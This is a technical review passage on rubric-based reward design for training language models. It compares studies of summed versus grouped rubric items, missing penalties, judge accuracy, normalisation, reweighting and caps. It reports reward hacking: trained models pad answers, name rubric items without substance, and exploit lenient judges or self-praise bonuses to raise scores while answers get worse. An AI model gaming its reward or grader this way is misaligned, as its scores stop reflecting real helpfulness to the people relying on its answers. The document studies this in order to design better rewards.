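Medicine has the highest reward for both edits and the largest fall. In science, naming something earns no points, because the items require work such as deriving a threshold energy. A model trained on science has to add real content to gain points, but its answers still become less focused.

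Writing doesn't fit this explanation. Extra material raises the score almost as much there as in medicine, yet the trained model improved by 16 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves the reason open. People who ask for a story or a report may want more developed text, whereas a patient often wants a decision. The untrained model also scored lower in writing (38.9, compared with 45.6 to 52.2 in the other domains), so it had more room to improve.

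The rubrics also differ between domains. The science rubrics are much shorter and include negative weights. Four domains aren't enough to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a decline in science, though it was smaller than in medicine. With the same accurate training judge, the science model's overall rating fell by 0.31 when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, compared with 0.95 for the medical model. The trained science model still won only 37.6% of those comparisons. With a less accurate training judge, ratings fell by 1.65 in science and 2.26 in medicine.

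Multiple-choice exams give a rough check on whether the models lost knowledge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical models scored lower on the MedQA exam after training, by 2.6 points at 4B and 0.2 at 8B. The science models gained 3.6 points at 4B and 6.9 at 8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 4B gain is uncertain because the three runs ranged from 39.4 to 48.0, and the untrained model scored 41.1. These results don't suggest a loss of knowledge nearly as large as the fall in appropriateness.

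### When the reader wants breadth

On ResearchQA, where breadth is the aim, training on the plain sum raised the 4B model's score from 51.8 to 62.9 and the 8B model's from 55.9 to 65.8. The plain sum had a small average lead over grouped items, but that lead is uncertain because it varied between runs. At 4B, it was 0.0, 1.3 and 4.1 points in the three runs. The model trained on grouped items tends to summarise the main research methods and sometimes leaves out niche ones that the other model lists. Someone preparing a systematic review could need those niche methods, even if most readers wouldn't miss them.

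Breadth also has drawbacks here. On 100 ResearchQA prompts per run, the trained model answered the main request about as often as before, but the proportion of answers free of unhelpful or repeated material fell by 35 to 36 percentage points, and the proportion that adapted to the user's situation fell by 14 to 18. A scholar collecting every known method might accept this, because finding a missing method takes more work than skipping a paragraph, but one choosing a method to use next week might not. ResearchQA's completeness score doesn't account for this difference in what readers need.

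### Rubric training that shortened answers

Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench tasks that involve health data, such as turning a patient's details into a structured clinical note. For each prompt, they selected about 11 of 29 reusable principles and averaged the verdicts, with a point off for each fault. The trained model's answers averaged 364 tokens (words or pieces of words), down from 683 before training. Answers from a model trained on the physicians' own rubrics for each conversation averaged 425.

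Several features of the training probably helped. One of the reusable principles is an item against long, redundant or wordy answers. The researchers also put the rubric in the model's prompt during training, so the model could read the requirements instead of inferring them from its reward.

The tasks often favour short answers. In one example, a user asks for a clinical note with a few facts about a child's ear infection. The original model adds physical findings the user never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model leaves them out, and the score rises from −0.25 to 0.82. Extra detail in a note like this is often invented, so adding it can lose points.

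The training was also much lighter than in the other studies. Yang and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours for all their training and evaluation, while Mahmoud and colleagues used about 580 for each 7B run, on faster GPUs. A penalty for moving too far from the original model may have further limited how much the model changed.

The result with the physicians' own rubrics still matters because those rubrics did not penalize length on every prompt. It suggests that a policy can learn to write shorter answers from separate rubric items if padding often makes an answer fail some of them. Yang and colleagues rightly warn that a short answer can still contain other shortcuts, such as stock phrases that satisfy the judge.

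### Larger models and human readers

There is little evidence on larger models. The 8B model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost more appropriateness than the 4B model. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with 14B and 32B models, but only with the less accurate training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Among items that this judge had just begun to credit, the share that all three frontier judges rejected started near 39% at every size and rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger models therefore also learned to exploit an inaccurate judge. But the experiment didn't test whether a 32B model trained with an accurate judge would write answers that judges without a rubric rate lower.

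OpenAI's results give some reason to expect a smaller problem in frontier models. Its GPT-5 models scored around 95 on the same physician-consensus items despite their long answers. But those results don't isolate the effect of rubric training, and even GPT-5.1's answers were much shorter than the trained 4B model's 11,700 characters.

Other training runs show related problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* cites several rubric-trained systems whose developers reported length bias and self-praising answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run in which the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score rose and then fell. The paper argues that a judge's bias would shift its scores by a constant amount rather than make them fall. That is true only if the bias stays constant, since a judge that disliked long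 answers could also give lower scores as answers grew longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version of their model only once, so chance may have affected their exact figures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows large differences between just three runs. In medicine, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, but the standard deviation between runs was 13.2 percentage points.

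Both studies also used only language models to judge the trained models. The frontier models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as judges agreed fairly well with medical and science experts about whether an answer met an item, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure. That makes their verdicts on items more credible, but it doesn't test their preferences between whole answers. Neither study asked patients or doctors which of the two models' answers they would rather receive.

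## Is the fault in the sum, the missing penalties, the judge or the length?

Most of the evidence suggests that summing the items and leaving out penalties together cause the tilt toward exhaustive answers, and that an inaccurate judge makes it worse. Length by itself seems to explain less, although nobody has tested it well. The main dispute is whether the fault lies in having too few items against bad content, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspect, or in adding items up, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues.

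### An inaccurate judge

If a judge credits items that an answer doesn't meet, a policy can learn to collect that credit. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the items that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated how much of their weight all three frontier judges rejected.

| Domain | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
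|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds. In 36% of cases the item had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35% the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted something merely close to the requirement.

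A better judge helps. With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3 after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6. The model's rubric-free rating fell less than half as much with the strong judge, but it still fell, so an inaccurate judge can't be the whole explanation. Some of the improvement may come from length, because answers grew 4.1 times longer under the weak judge and only 2.8 times longer under the strong one.

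A faulty judge can also do damage when nothing else is wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers gave answers a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to earn the bonus while the score without it levelled off or fell. They chose the size of the bonus, so the experiment can't show how much harm real judges do.

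In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested real judges by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for an item during training and having GPT-5.5 remove everything that met the item. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. In one example, an item requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it credit anyway. If GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content, the true error rates are lower, but probably still high.

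The judge also affects the effective weights in the sum, which can change the ranking of two answers. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' scores into three parts:

$$R_i-R_j=B_{ij}+G_{ij}+E_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is the difference that would remain if the judge separated good answers from bad ones equally sharply on every item. $G_{ij}$ is the effect of the judge separating them more sharply on some items than on others, and $E_{ij}$ is the rest of the judge's error. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the answer that met more items scored higher in 99.0% of pairs where $G_{ij}$ favoured it, but in only 86.4% where $G_{ij}$ favoured the other answer.

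### Missing penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the shortage of absence items in their rubrics. They call their evidence correlational and suggest reweighting the items and adding negative ones as the next experiments.

The science results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are evidence against the simple explanation that penalties were missing. The science rubrics already contained penalties, and the trained model still became less focused. But those penalties may have covered scientific mistakes rather than padding.

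In a better test, the researchers added one item to every medical rubric. It requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave it the same weight as an average group in their grouped rubrics, which is between a sixth and a third of all the points. With the rest of the rubric and the way points were summed unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, and coverage rose slightly.

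This supports the missing-penalties account, with two reservations. The new item asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' items that measure appropriateness, so the training partly targeted what the test measures. The training judge also applied the new item badly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the item, it rated 52% of the failures as unwarranted.

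### Changing only the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the most direct tests of the sum. The researchers trained the same 4B model on the same medical prompts and changed one part of the method at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results, and the figures are averages of three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
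| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed items | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Summed items, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed items, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

In the grouped version, a set of items earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. Grouping the items this way recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by training on the sum, about a third, without adding any requirement. Coverage is also higher, so the model didn't avoid the damage by learning less. The result ranged from 31.9 to 38.8 between runs, and even the lowest was above the best run with the plain sum (28.4).

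Holistic scoring recovers slightly more, but it is a less clean test because it may supply some of the missing penalties as well as remove the sum. A judge that rates the whole answer can mark it down for faults that no item mentions.

Grouping the items helped more in dialogue than in science. On the four general questions about focus and fit, the dialogue model scored 45.6 before training, 38.2 after training with the sum, and 45.9 after training with the same items grouped. In science, grouping raised the score only from 41.0 to 43.6, still far below the 52.2 before training. These are single runs, but they suggest that the sum could be the whole problem in dialogue and only a small part of it in science. The researchers think that long, substantial science requirements are too much for the judge to check as a group.

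*LongTraceRL* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea of compensation. Its model learns to answer questions about long contexts, with a reward that combines the correctness of the final answer with a rubric score. When wrong answers could also earn rubric credit, the average benchmark result fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the reward pushed the model towards listing entities from the context. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* raises the same concern about compensation in weighted sums.

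### Length, the KL penalty and fine-tuning

The researchers shortened answers by halving the maximum length. Appropriateness rose by only 1.1 points, and they conclude that length is not the cause. But the shortened answers still ran to 6,800 characters, more than twice the length of the untrained model's. If most of the harm occurs between 3,000 and 6,800 characters, this experiment would miss it.

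Length can't explain everything, though. The model trained on grouped items wrote 10,400 characters on average and still scored 7.8 points higher than the one that wrote 6,800. Another test limited both models to 2,048 tokens. One was trained on the sum and the other on groups with failure clauses, which cancel a group's points if the answer has a named fault. DeepSeek preferred the model trained with failure clauses in 83% of medical pairs with a clear winner. But the limit probably cut off many of the summed model's answers, which would make them look worse.

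A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the original model. The researchers tried three strengths with both rewards:

| KL strength | Sum: appropriateness / coverage | Groups with failure clauses: appropriateness / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

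With the summed reward, the penalty on drift from the original model protects appropriateness only when it is strong enough to stop most of the learning. At a strength of 0.01, the choice of reward makes a 20-point difference, so too much drift is not a sufficient explanation. The researchers had predicted that the grouped reward would lead by at least 10 points at 0.005 and at least 5 at 0.04. It led by 11.1 and 4.3, so the first prediction held and the second narrowly failed.

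Length could also explain some of the results of these runs. Every reinforcement learning run that kept appropriateness at 48 or above averaged fewer than 5,000 characters per answer. But Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL penalty and a 2,000-token limit in all their main runs, and judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained models.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, had the opposite effect from training on the sum. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score. The answers were published with RubricHub, and each was the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. A summed score can therefore be a reasonable way to choose among a few existing answers, but it seems to become harmful when a model has hundreds of training steps to find new ways to raise it. The comparison doesn't isolate this difference, because fine-tuning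 also gave the model good answers to copy.

### Editing answers before training

If the sum rewards the wrong things, this should be visible before any training. Besides naming items and adding material, the researchers made several other edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored the edited answers under different rewards. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100.

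| Edit | Summed items | Grouped word for word | Groups with failure clauses | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

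When item scores are summed, an answer should gain about 6 points by dropping its key advice and naming one rubric item. Grouping the items removes the gain from naming them but does little to discourage the needless test, because no item penalises it. Holistic scoring does penalise the test, which supports the suspicion that a judge rating the whole answer applies standards that aren't in the rubric.

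Deleting the key advice lowers the score very little under every version, which fits poorly with the explanation that the fault is in the sum. If grouping helped by making the crucial decision essential, the deletion should have lowered the score much more. Most groups had probably already failed because some other item was missing, so the answer had no points left to lose there. Grouping may therefore help mainly because isolated facts no longer earn points.

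The judge may also be partly responsible. In the rubric for the car accident, the item on urgent warning signs is worth 10 of 233 points, or 4.3%. If the judge detected a deletion only 18% to 30% of the time, as in Fan and Yoon's test, removing the warning signs would lower the score by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points on average. The measured drop from deleting key advice, 0.9, is in that range. This is only suggestive, since the training judge was a different model and some answers may have repeated the advice elsewhere.

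### Two ways to profit from extra material

A policy can gain points by naming things or by elaborating on them. Both work in medicine, but naming has no detectable effect in science. There, 195 of the 300 edited answers kept exactly the same reward, compared with 37 in medicine. The science model's decline therefore seems to come from elaboration alone.

Unneeded detail, such as a derivation, takes time to read even when it is correct, and elaboration damaged the answers' focus more than naming did. Across the four domains, elaboration reduced the share of answers free of unhelpful or repeated material by 25 to 38 percentage points, while naming reduced it by 17 to 29.

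Grouping rubric items addresses the reward for naming things, but elaboration can still raise the score. In a small test that made answers roughly 70% to 105% longer, the added material raised the summed reward by 41.4 points and the reward from groups with failure clauses by 48.8 points on 35 medical answers. On 108 science answers, the gains were 19.5 and 28.9 points. A new paragraph can supply the last missing item in a group and so earn the whole group's points. This probably explains why models trained on grouped items still write around 10,000 characters.

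### How much each account explains

In the ankle example, the exhaustive answer won because the total weight of the items that only it met, $E$, was larger than the total weight of the items that only the short answer met, $S$. Grouping items lowers $E$ because isolated facts stop earning points. Penalties and quality items raise $S$. Either change can reverse the ranking, so finding that one works doesn't rule out the other explanation.

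The published runs allow a rough comparison of the two changes, shown here with two different judges of appropriateness:

| Training reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Summed items | 26.0 | 14.4 |
| Summed items plus the appropriateness item | 34.2 | 18.0 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 22.4 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 20.3 |
| Groups with failure clauses plus the appropriateness item | 43.1 | 22.6 |
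| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 33.7 |

Grouping and the extra item help about equally when DeepSeek is the judge, but grouping helps more than twice as much as the extra item when Luna is the judge. With DeepSeek, combining them recovers 61% of the loss, nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they correct partly different problems.

Both judges rated all of these models below the untrained model. Only Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, gave the model trained on holistic scores about the same rating as the untrained model (77.8 against 78.0).

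Failure clauses complicate the case for blaming the sum, because they are a kind of penalty. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both changes the aggregation and adds penalties, so its success can't show which change was responsible. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, less than the typical difference between runs. However, the researchers removed only sentences with certain explicit phrases, so some failure conditions probably remained.

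The printed clauses also don't look much like the penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues have in mind. In the car-accident rubric, the clauses list ten ways to fail. Six are omissions, such as leaving out a scan or a closing summary, and none mentions padding. We can therefore infer little from the weak effect of removing such clauses about what penalties for irrelevant or false material would do.

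The sum probably causes a substantial part of the loss in medicine, perhaps a third, and the lack of quality items and penalties probably causes another substantial part. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* goes too far in treating aggregation as the main cause, because its own results show that adding one item under the plain sum can reduce the loss almost as much as changing the aggregation, at least by DeepSeek's ratings.

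Some of the remaining loss may come from the judge. The researchers changed the judge when evaluating the models but used only Doubao-mini for the rubric rewards in training. Doubao-lite passed the untrained model on 27.5% of the physicians' items where DeepSeek failed it. For the models trained on the sum, this rose to between 44% and 46%. An increase this large suggests that these models had also learned to write answers that Doubao judges overrate.

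### An experiment to separate the accounts

The most direct experiment would compare the failure clauses with ordinary penalty items for the same faults. One model would train on groups that lose all their points when a clause applies. Another would train on a sum that deducts points for those faults but lets the model earn them back elsewhere. If the two models were equally appropriate, the problem would be the missing penalties rather than compensation. If the model trained on the sum did much worse, the problem would be the ability to compensate. The clauses would have to cover padding and false claims as well as omissions.

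A larger experiment could also vary the judge. Combining summed or grouped items, rubrics with or without penalties, and a weak or strong training judge gives eight versions. Mahmoud and colleagues needed roughly 580 GPU-hours per 7B run, so three runs of each version would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a university group but little for a large developer.

The added penalties should carry the same share of points in both kinds of rubric, and the people who write the penalties shouldn't see the items that measure appropriateness. Each version would also need a run with answers limited to about 3,000 characters, the untrained model's average, because the published test of length stopped at more than twice that. Doctors and patients would then choose between the answers without seeing any rubric. If they still preferred the untrained model's answers at equal length, length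 could not explain their preference.

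## Does normalising or reweighting the items restore the balance?

Averaging the items within each category can restore the balance if the quality items have their own category and it carries a large enough share of the score. The other common kinds of normalising don't change how answers rank. Reweighting can help in principle, but researchers have mostly tested it with rubric scores, which detect the tilt poorly.

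### Dividing by the points available

Dividing scores by the points available doesn't change the ranking of answers to one prompt. Neither does standardising scores within a group, as GRPO does, because it shifts and rescales every score equally. The two main training studies did both, and their medical models still learned to write exhaustive answers.

Standardising can also cancel an importance weight. Suppose the answers in a group differ on only one item, worth $w$ points, and a share $p$ of them meet it. Each answer that meets the item then has an advantage of

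$$A=\frac{w(1-p)}{w\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

If eight answers score the same except that one earns credit for a reminder to drink water, that answer's advantage is about 2.6 whether the reminder is worth 1 point or 10. An item's weight affects training only relative to the weights of other items on which the same answers differ.

### Averaging within categories

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, score each category separately and then average the categories:

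$$R_{\text{cat}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{j\in C_k}w_j s_j}{\sum_{j\in C_k}w_j}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories that have at least one item in the rubric, and $C_k$ is the set of items in category $k$. In the ankle example, this has the same effect as dividing three points among the nine facts, so the short answer wins:

| Answer | Facts | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
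| Short | 4/9 = 0.44 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Exhaustive | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0/3 = 0.00 | 0.50 |

Each fact now adds 1/18 to the score and each quality item 1/6.

The result depends on how the writer draws the categories. If fracture signs, home treatment and recovery are three categories and quality is a fourth, the short answer scores (1 + ⅓ + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.58, and the exhaustive answer scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.75. The plain sum gives the same scores, so splitting a category can bring back the tilt toward exhaustive answers, just as splitting an item can.

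The writer also has to choose each category's share of the score. With two categories, the short answer wins if quality's share is more than 5/14, or about 36%. Equal shares give quality 50%, so the short answer would still win if quality's share were somewhat smaller. But the right share depends on what the reader needs, so it can't be worked out from the rubric alone.

Reweighting by existing category labels may not help much. In one HealthBench conversation, a user who takes cough syrup every morning and has a daily energy drink feels jittery. An item for recommending that the user check the syrup's ingredients belongs to the category "context awareness", while one for recommending a change in caffeine intake belongs to "completeness". An answer can meet either item by adding a sentence, so giving the two categories equal shares of the score would only balance one kind of listable content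 against another.

Tyagi and colleagues trained three small models on HealthBench and three on questions about images, using either category averages or the plain weighted sum. Training on category averages led to higher test scores in all six cases, by 0.8 to 1.7 points out of 100. For the image questions, the test score was the plain weighted sum, so the models trained on category averages did better on that measure than the models trained on it directly. This suggests that averaging made learning more efficient, but it is little evidence of whether the answers were judged better.

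A quality category may also apply to few prompts. In the image rubrics, style and presentation account for only 2.8% of the items. With an average of 8.4 items per prompt, at most a quarter of the prompts have a style item, and reweighting cannot give style a larger share of the score in the rest. If a rubric has one style item and items in four other categories, weighting the categories equally gives the style item a fifth of the score, so one mistaken verdict on it moves the score by 20 points out of 100.

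### Importance weights

Writers can instead give each item a weight for its importance. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label the items, then assigned the numbers themselves. The last column below applies their numbers to the mix of labels in their medical rubrics:

| Label | Share of items | Weight | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 31% | 1.0 | 42% |
| Important | 34% | 0.7 | 33% |
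| Optional | 22% | 0.3 | 9% |
| Pitfall | 13% | 0.9 | 16% |

The labels more than halve the influence of optional items, which should discourage padding, at least where it satisfies items the model has labelled optional. The labels do less to restore the balance between facts and quality, because many essential items are facts. In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, the formula and the safe dose are both essential and carry the same weight.

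The labels made little difference in training. A model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. HealthBench rewards coverage, so a model trained on a few essential items would probably score lower even if readers liked its answers. The comparison shows that the labels aren't needed for a high rubric score, but they could still matter in other ways.

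Gunjal and colleagues also tested something close to the opposite extreme, a fixed list of equally weighted generic items for every prompt, such as that the answer is concise and contains correct information. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which they attribute to the missing detail. The HealthBench score again favours specific content, but the generic list also did worse on a multiple-choice science exam, so moving all the weight to general qualities is probably a mistake.

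A fixed scale of weights can also be too narrow for a long rubric. Suppose an exhaustive answer fails two quality items that a short answer passes, but gains 10 extra facts worth one point each. The short answer wins only if the quality items are worth more than 5 points each. With 20 extra facts, they must be worth more than 10 points each, which a scale from 1 to 10 doesn't allow. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses weights out of 100, which leaves far more room, but the writer or model still has to assign high enough weights. Category shares adjust to the number of facts automatically. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reweighting the summed items did not reduce the loss of appropriateness.

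### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $z$ and treats the judge's verdicts as evidence about it. The probability that an answer meets item $j$ is

$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

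where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1.

Here $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the item, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, how steeply that chance rises around that point. For example, if an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, an answer of quality 0 meets it 16% of the time and an answer of quality 2 meets it 84% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, those chances become 2% and 98%, so the verdict is much stronger evidence of which answer is better.

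A small network reads the prompt and the item and predicts both parameters. The judge then gives its usual yes-or-no verdicts, and the method looks for the quality that best explains the whole pattern:

$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\left[\sum_j\log P(\text{verdict}_j\mid z)-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

The last term keeps the estimate from becoming extreme when there are few items. GRPO uses $\hat z$ as the reward. After each training step, the network adjusts its predictions to the latest verdicts, because an item that was hard for the untrained model may become easy.

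Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. Suppose two items both have discrimination 1, with difficulties 0 and 2, and $\sigma_z$ is 1. An answer that meets only the harder item gets an estimated quality of about 0.6, and one that meets only the easier item gets about 0.4. A plain sum with equal weights would score them the same. The reweighting partly corrects the plain sum's tendency to give a reminder as much credit as a difficult triage decision.

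Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics covering medicine, science and general tasks. On average the model met 75.1% of the items, against 73.4% when trained on the sum. In medicine and science, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points on items of medium or greater difficulty. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the overall gain didn't appear in other models. Qwen3.5-2B met 0.2 points fewer items than with the sum, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met 0.1 points more.

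### When most items measure thoroughness

The method assumes that every item indicates the same quality, so a better answer is more likely to meet each one. This is false in the ankle example, where the longer answer is more likely to contain the facts but less likely to put the recommendation first.

Nine of the twelve items in such a rubric rise and fall together, so thoroughness best explains the verdicts. The three quality items move the other way, but discriminations in the model can't be negative, so theirs can only fall to near zero. The training procedure also pulls discriminations towards 1, which would soften the effect.

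If the curve is logistic instead of normal, the ranking depends only on the total discrimination of the items each answer meets. Suppose each fact has a discrimination of 1 and each quality item 0.2. The short answer's total is then 4.6 and the exhaustive answer's is 9. The method has made the tilt worse, because the exhaustive answer led by only 2 under the plain sum and now leads by 4.4.

The method's mathematics gives little protection against a tilt toward exhaustive answers. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected summed score always rises with $z$. They present this as a reassuring sign that the two rewards agree, but it also means that if the sum measures thoroughness, $z$ probably does too. They also prove that $\hat z$ always rises when an answer meets one more item and the other verdicts stay the same, so adding material can still raise the score.

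They did check whether one quality was enough to explain their data. It accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of items. This supports the idea that the items share one quality, but that quality could be thoroughness. Their model also treats a bias that raises many items together as quality. In another experiment, they added artificial errors to the verdicts. When these made the judge too lenient towards longer answers, their method recovered the correct training signal slightly less well than a plain count of items met.

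Using the same parameters to choose which items the judge checks can also save money. A model trained with half the items scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full sum. But the maximum information an item can give about $z$ is proportional to the square of its discrimination. A quality item with a discrimination of 0.2 could give at most 4% as much information as a fact with a discrimination of 1, so the judge would seldom check it.

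Models trained with Rubric Response Theory wrote shorter answers than models trained on the sum in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which counts against this pessimism. Depending on the model, the typical answer was 11% to 48% shorter. If the hidden quality had simply been length, answers should have grown longer. Perhaps padding rarely helps an answer meet the hard items that the method rewards most. Meeting about as many items in fewer words is arguably a better result than the 1.7 points, especially for the two models whose scores hardly changed. But Yazdani and colleagues measured success by items met and points earned, so we don't know whether readers would prefer the shorter answers.

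### Weights that change during training

Tyagi and colleagues go beyond category averages with POW3R, which adjusts the weights inside each category as the policy learns. They found that a new policy could learn nothing from many of the items, because they didn't distinguish between its answers. Across 1,300 prompts, 17% to 26% of the items were met by every answer in the group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. An item's importance weight had almost no relation to whether it distinguished between the answers.

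POW3R therefore raises the weight of items on which the answers differ. If a share $p_j$ of the answers meet item $j$, its spread is $g_j=\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. Leaving out some smoothing, the method multiplies the item's weight by

$$\alpha_j=\operatorname{clip}_{[0.67,\,1.5]}\left(\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{g_j}{\bar g}\right),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average spread in the category. The limits stop any item from gaining more than half its original weight or losing more than a third, before the method rescales the category to its fixed share.

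This improved rubric scores by another 0.8 to 2.2 points over category averages, and on the image questions the model reached the same scores in a fraction of the training steps. Yazdani and colleagues tested POW3R on their own data, where it beat the plain sum by 0.9 points. They also tested Cook and colleagues' DIVA, which weights each item by how much its scores vary across answers. DIVA scored 0.7 points below the plain sum when they counted points earned.

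Neither method is designed to restore the balance between facts and quality, and weighting items by spread can favour easy ones. In the earlier example, a policy makes the right triage decision in 2% of its answers and includes a reminder to drink water in 30%. If these are the only two items in a category and have equal importance weights, POW3R's formula gives the reminder about 1.7 times the weight of the triage decision. The triage decision gets more weight only once nearly every answer includes the reminder.

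But the adjustment could also help. Suppose that before training, every answer starts with a clear recommendation, so an item that requires one gives the policy no training signal. If training then produces some long answers that bury the recommendation, verdicts on that item begin to differ, and POW3R raises its weight relative to others in its category. The protection is modest because $\alpha_j$ is limited and the category's total share never changes.

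Fan and Yoon's method in MetaRubric uses errors found in the policy's answers to reweight groups of items and revise the items themselves. This is better suited to restoring balance than relying on spread, since it can react to a fault that every answer shares. Spread can't reveal such a fault because the answers don't differ on it.

### Weights learned from preferences

Fan and colleagues list four sources of weights: designers, preference data, adaptation during training and correlations between items. Preference data is the most promising for this problem because it can show how much quality matters to the people who read the answers. Hashemi and colleagues, whom Yazdani and colleagues cite, trained a network to predict human ratings from a judge's rubric answers.

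A simple version would learn one weight for facts, $w_f$, and one for quality items, $w_q$. For the ankle answers, it would predict

$$P(\text{reader prefers the short answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3w_q-5w_f)}}.$$

If most readers preferred the short answer, $w_q$ would have to be more than 1⅔ times $w_f$. Comparisons from many prompts would narrow down the ratio. Each weight has to apply to a type of item, because a rubric written for one prompt has items that don't appear in other rubrics.

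The ratio would also vary by task, so a value fitted to medical questions might not suit a survey of research. Preference data can itself be biased towards length, so weights learned from careless ratings might reproduce the tilt.

Weights fitted to readers' comparisons may also become outdated during training. Readers might compare answers of 2,000 or 3,000 characters, while the policy later writes answers of 10,000. A buried recommendation is a nuisance in a short answer and may be dangerous in a very long one, so failing that item could matter more as answers grow. Developers would need to collect new comparisons during training and fit the weights again.

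## Do caps, vetoes and length limits work better?

In theory, a cap on the credit for facts should work better than reweighting, because extra facts stop earning points once an answer reaches the cap. But there is little evidence from training. Researchers have measured two other methods more carefully, clipping the judge's scores and dropping items at random, and neither changes the balance between facts and quality much.

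### Capping the credit for facts

Suppose the ankle rubric keeps its nine fact items and three quality items, at one point each, but pays for no more than $C$ facts. An answer with $n$ facts that meets $q$ quality items then scores

$$R=\frac{\min(n,C)+q}{C+3}.$$

The short answer has four facts and meets all three quality items. The exhaustive one has nine facts and meets none.

| Cap on facts | Short answer | Exhaustive answer |
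|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 7 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| None | 7/12 = 0.58 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

The short answer wins with any cap below 7, so the designer doesn't have to get the number exactly right. But a cap of 5 that suits a question about a twisted ankle would be far too low for a survey of a research field, so someone has to decide how many facts a good answer to each prompt needs.

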